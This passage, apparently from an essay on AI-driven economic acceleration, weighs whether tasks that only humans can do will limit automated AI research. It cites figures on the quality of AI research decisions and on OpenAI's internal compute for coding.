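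The best counterargument is that a bottleneck creates the incentive to remove it. In the first worked example, once the response to AI labour has fallen to 0.09, the tasks that still need people account for 91% of the value of all labour. A company that automates a few more of these tasks gains far more than one that improves AI's performance on tasks it already does, so research will move towards the bottleneck. Unlike past machines, which each did one job, an AI system that gets better at reasoning may take over many tasks at once. *From AGI to ASI* adds that it would be a strong assumption to expect negligible effects from hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers. The counterargument also doesn't require infinite gains, since the limits calculated above would still allow at least 72 times as much effective labour if people always had to do 5% of the tasks.

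Human-only tasks seem most likely to disappear in AI research, because most of the work takes place on computers. The evidence is mixed on whether AI can do the hardest part, deciding what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. They also cite a study in which AI systems were still weak in both research taste and execution. Drug trials, chip factories and construction have many more steps that better reasoning alone can't shorten. Bottlenecks are therefore more likely to stop acceleration from spreading through the economy than to stop it from starting in software.

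Spending inside AI companies could show early on which side is right. If automation isn't keeping up, AI's share of research costs should fall as AI labour becomes more abundant. Internal coding's share of OpenAI's research computing rose 100-fold, as mentioned earlier, which suggests the opposite. But that share probably started out tiny, and the figure leaves out salaries, so it can't show whether AI's share of research costs would keep rising once only the difficult tasks were left to humans.
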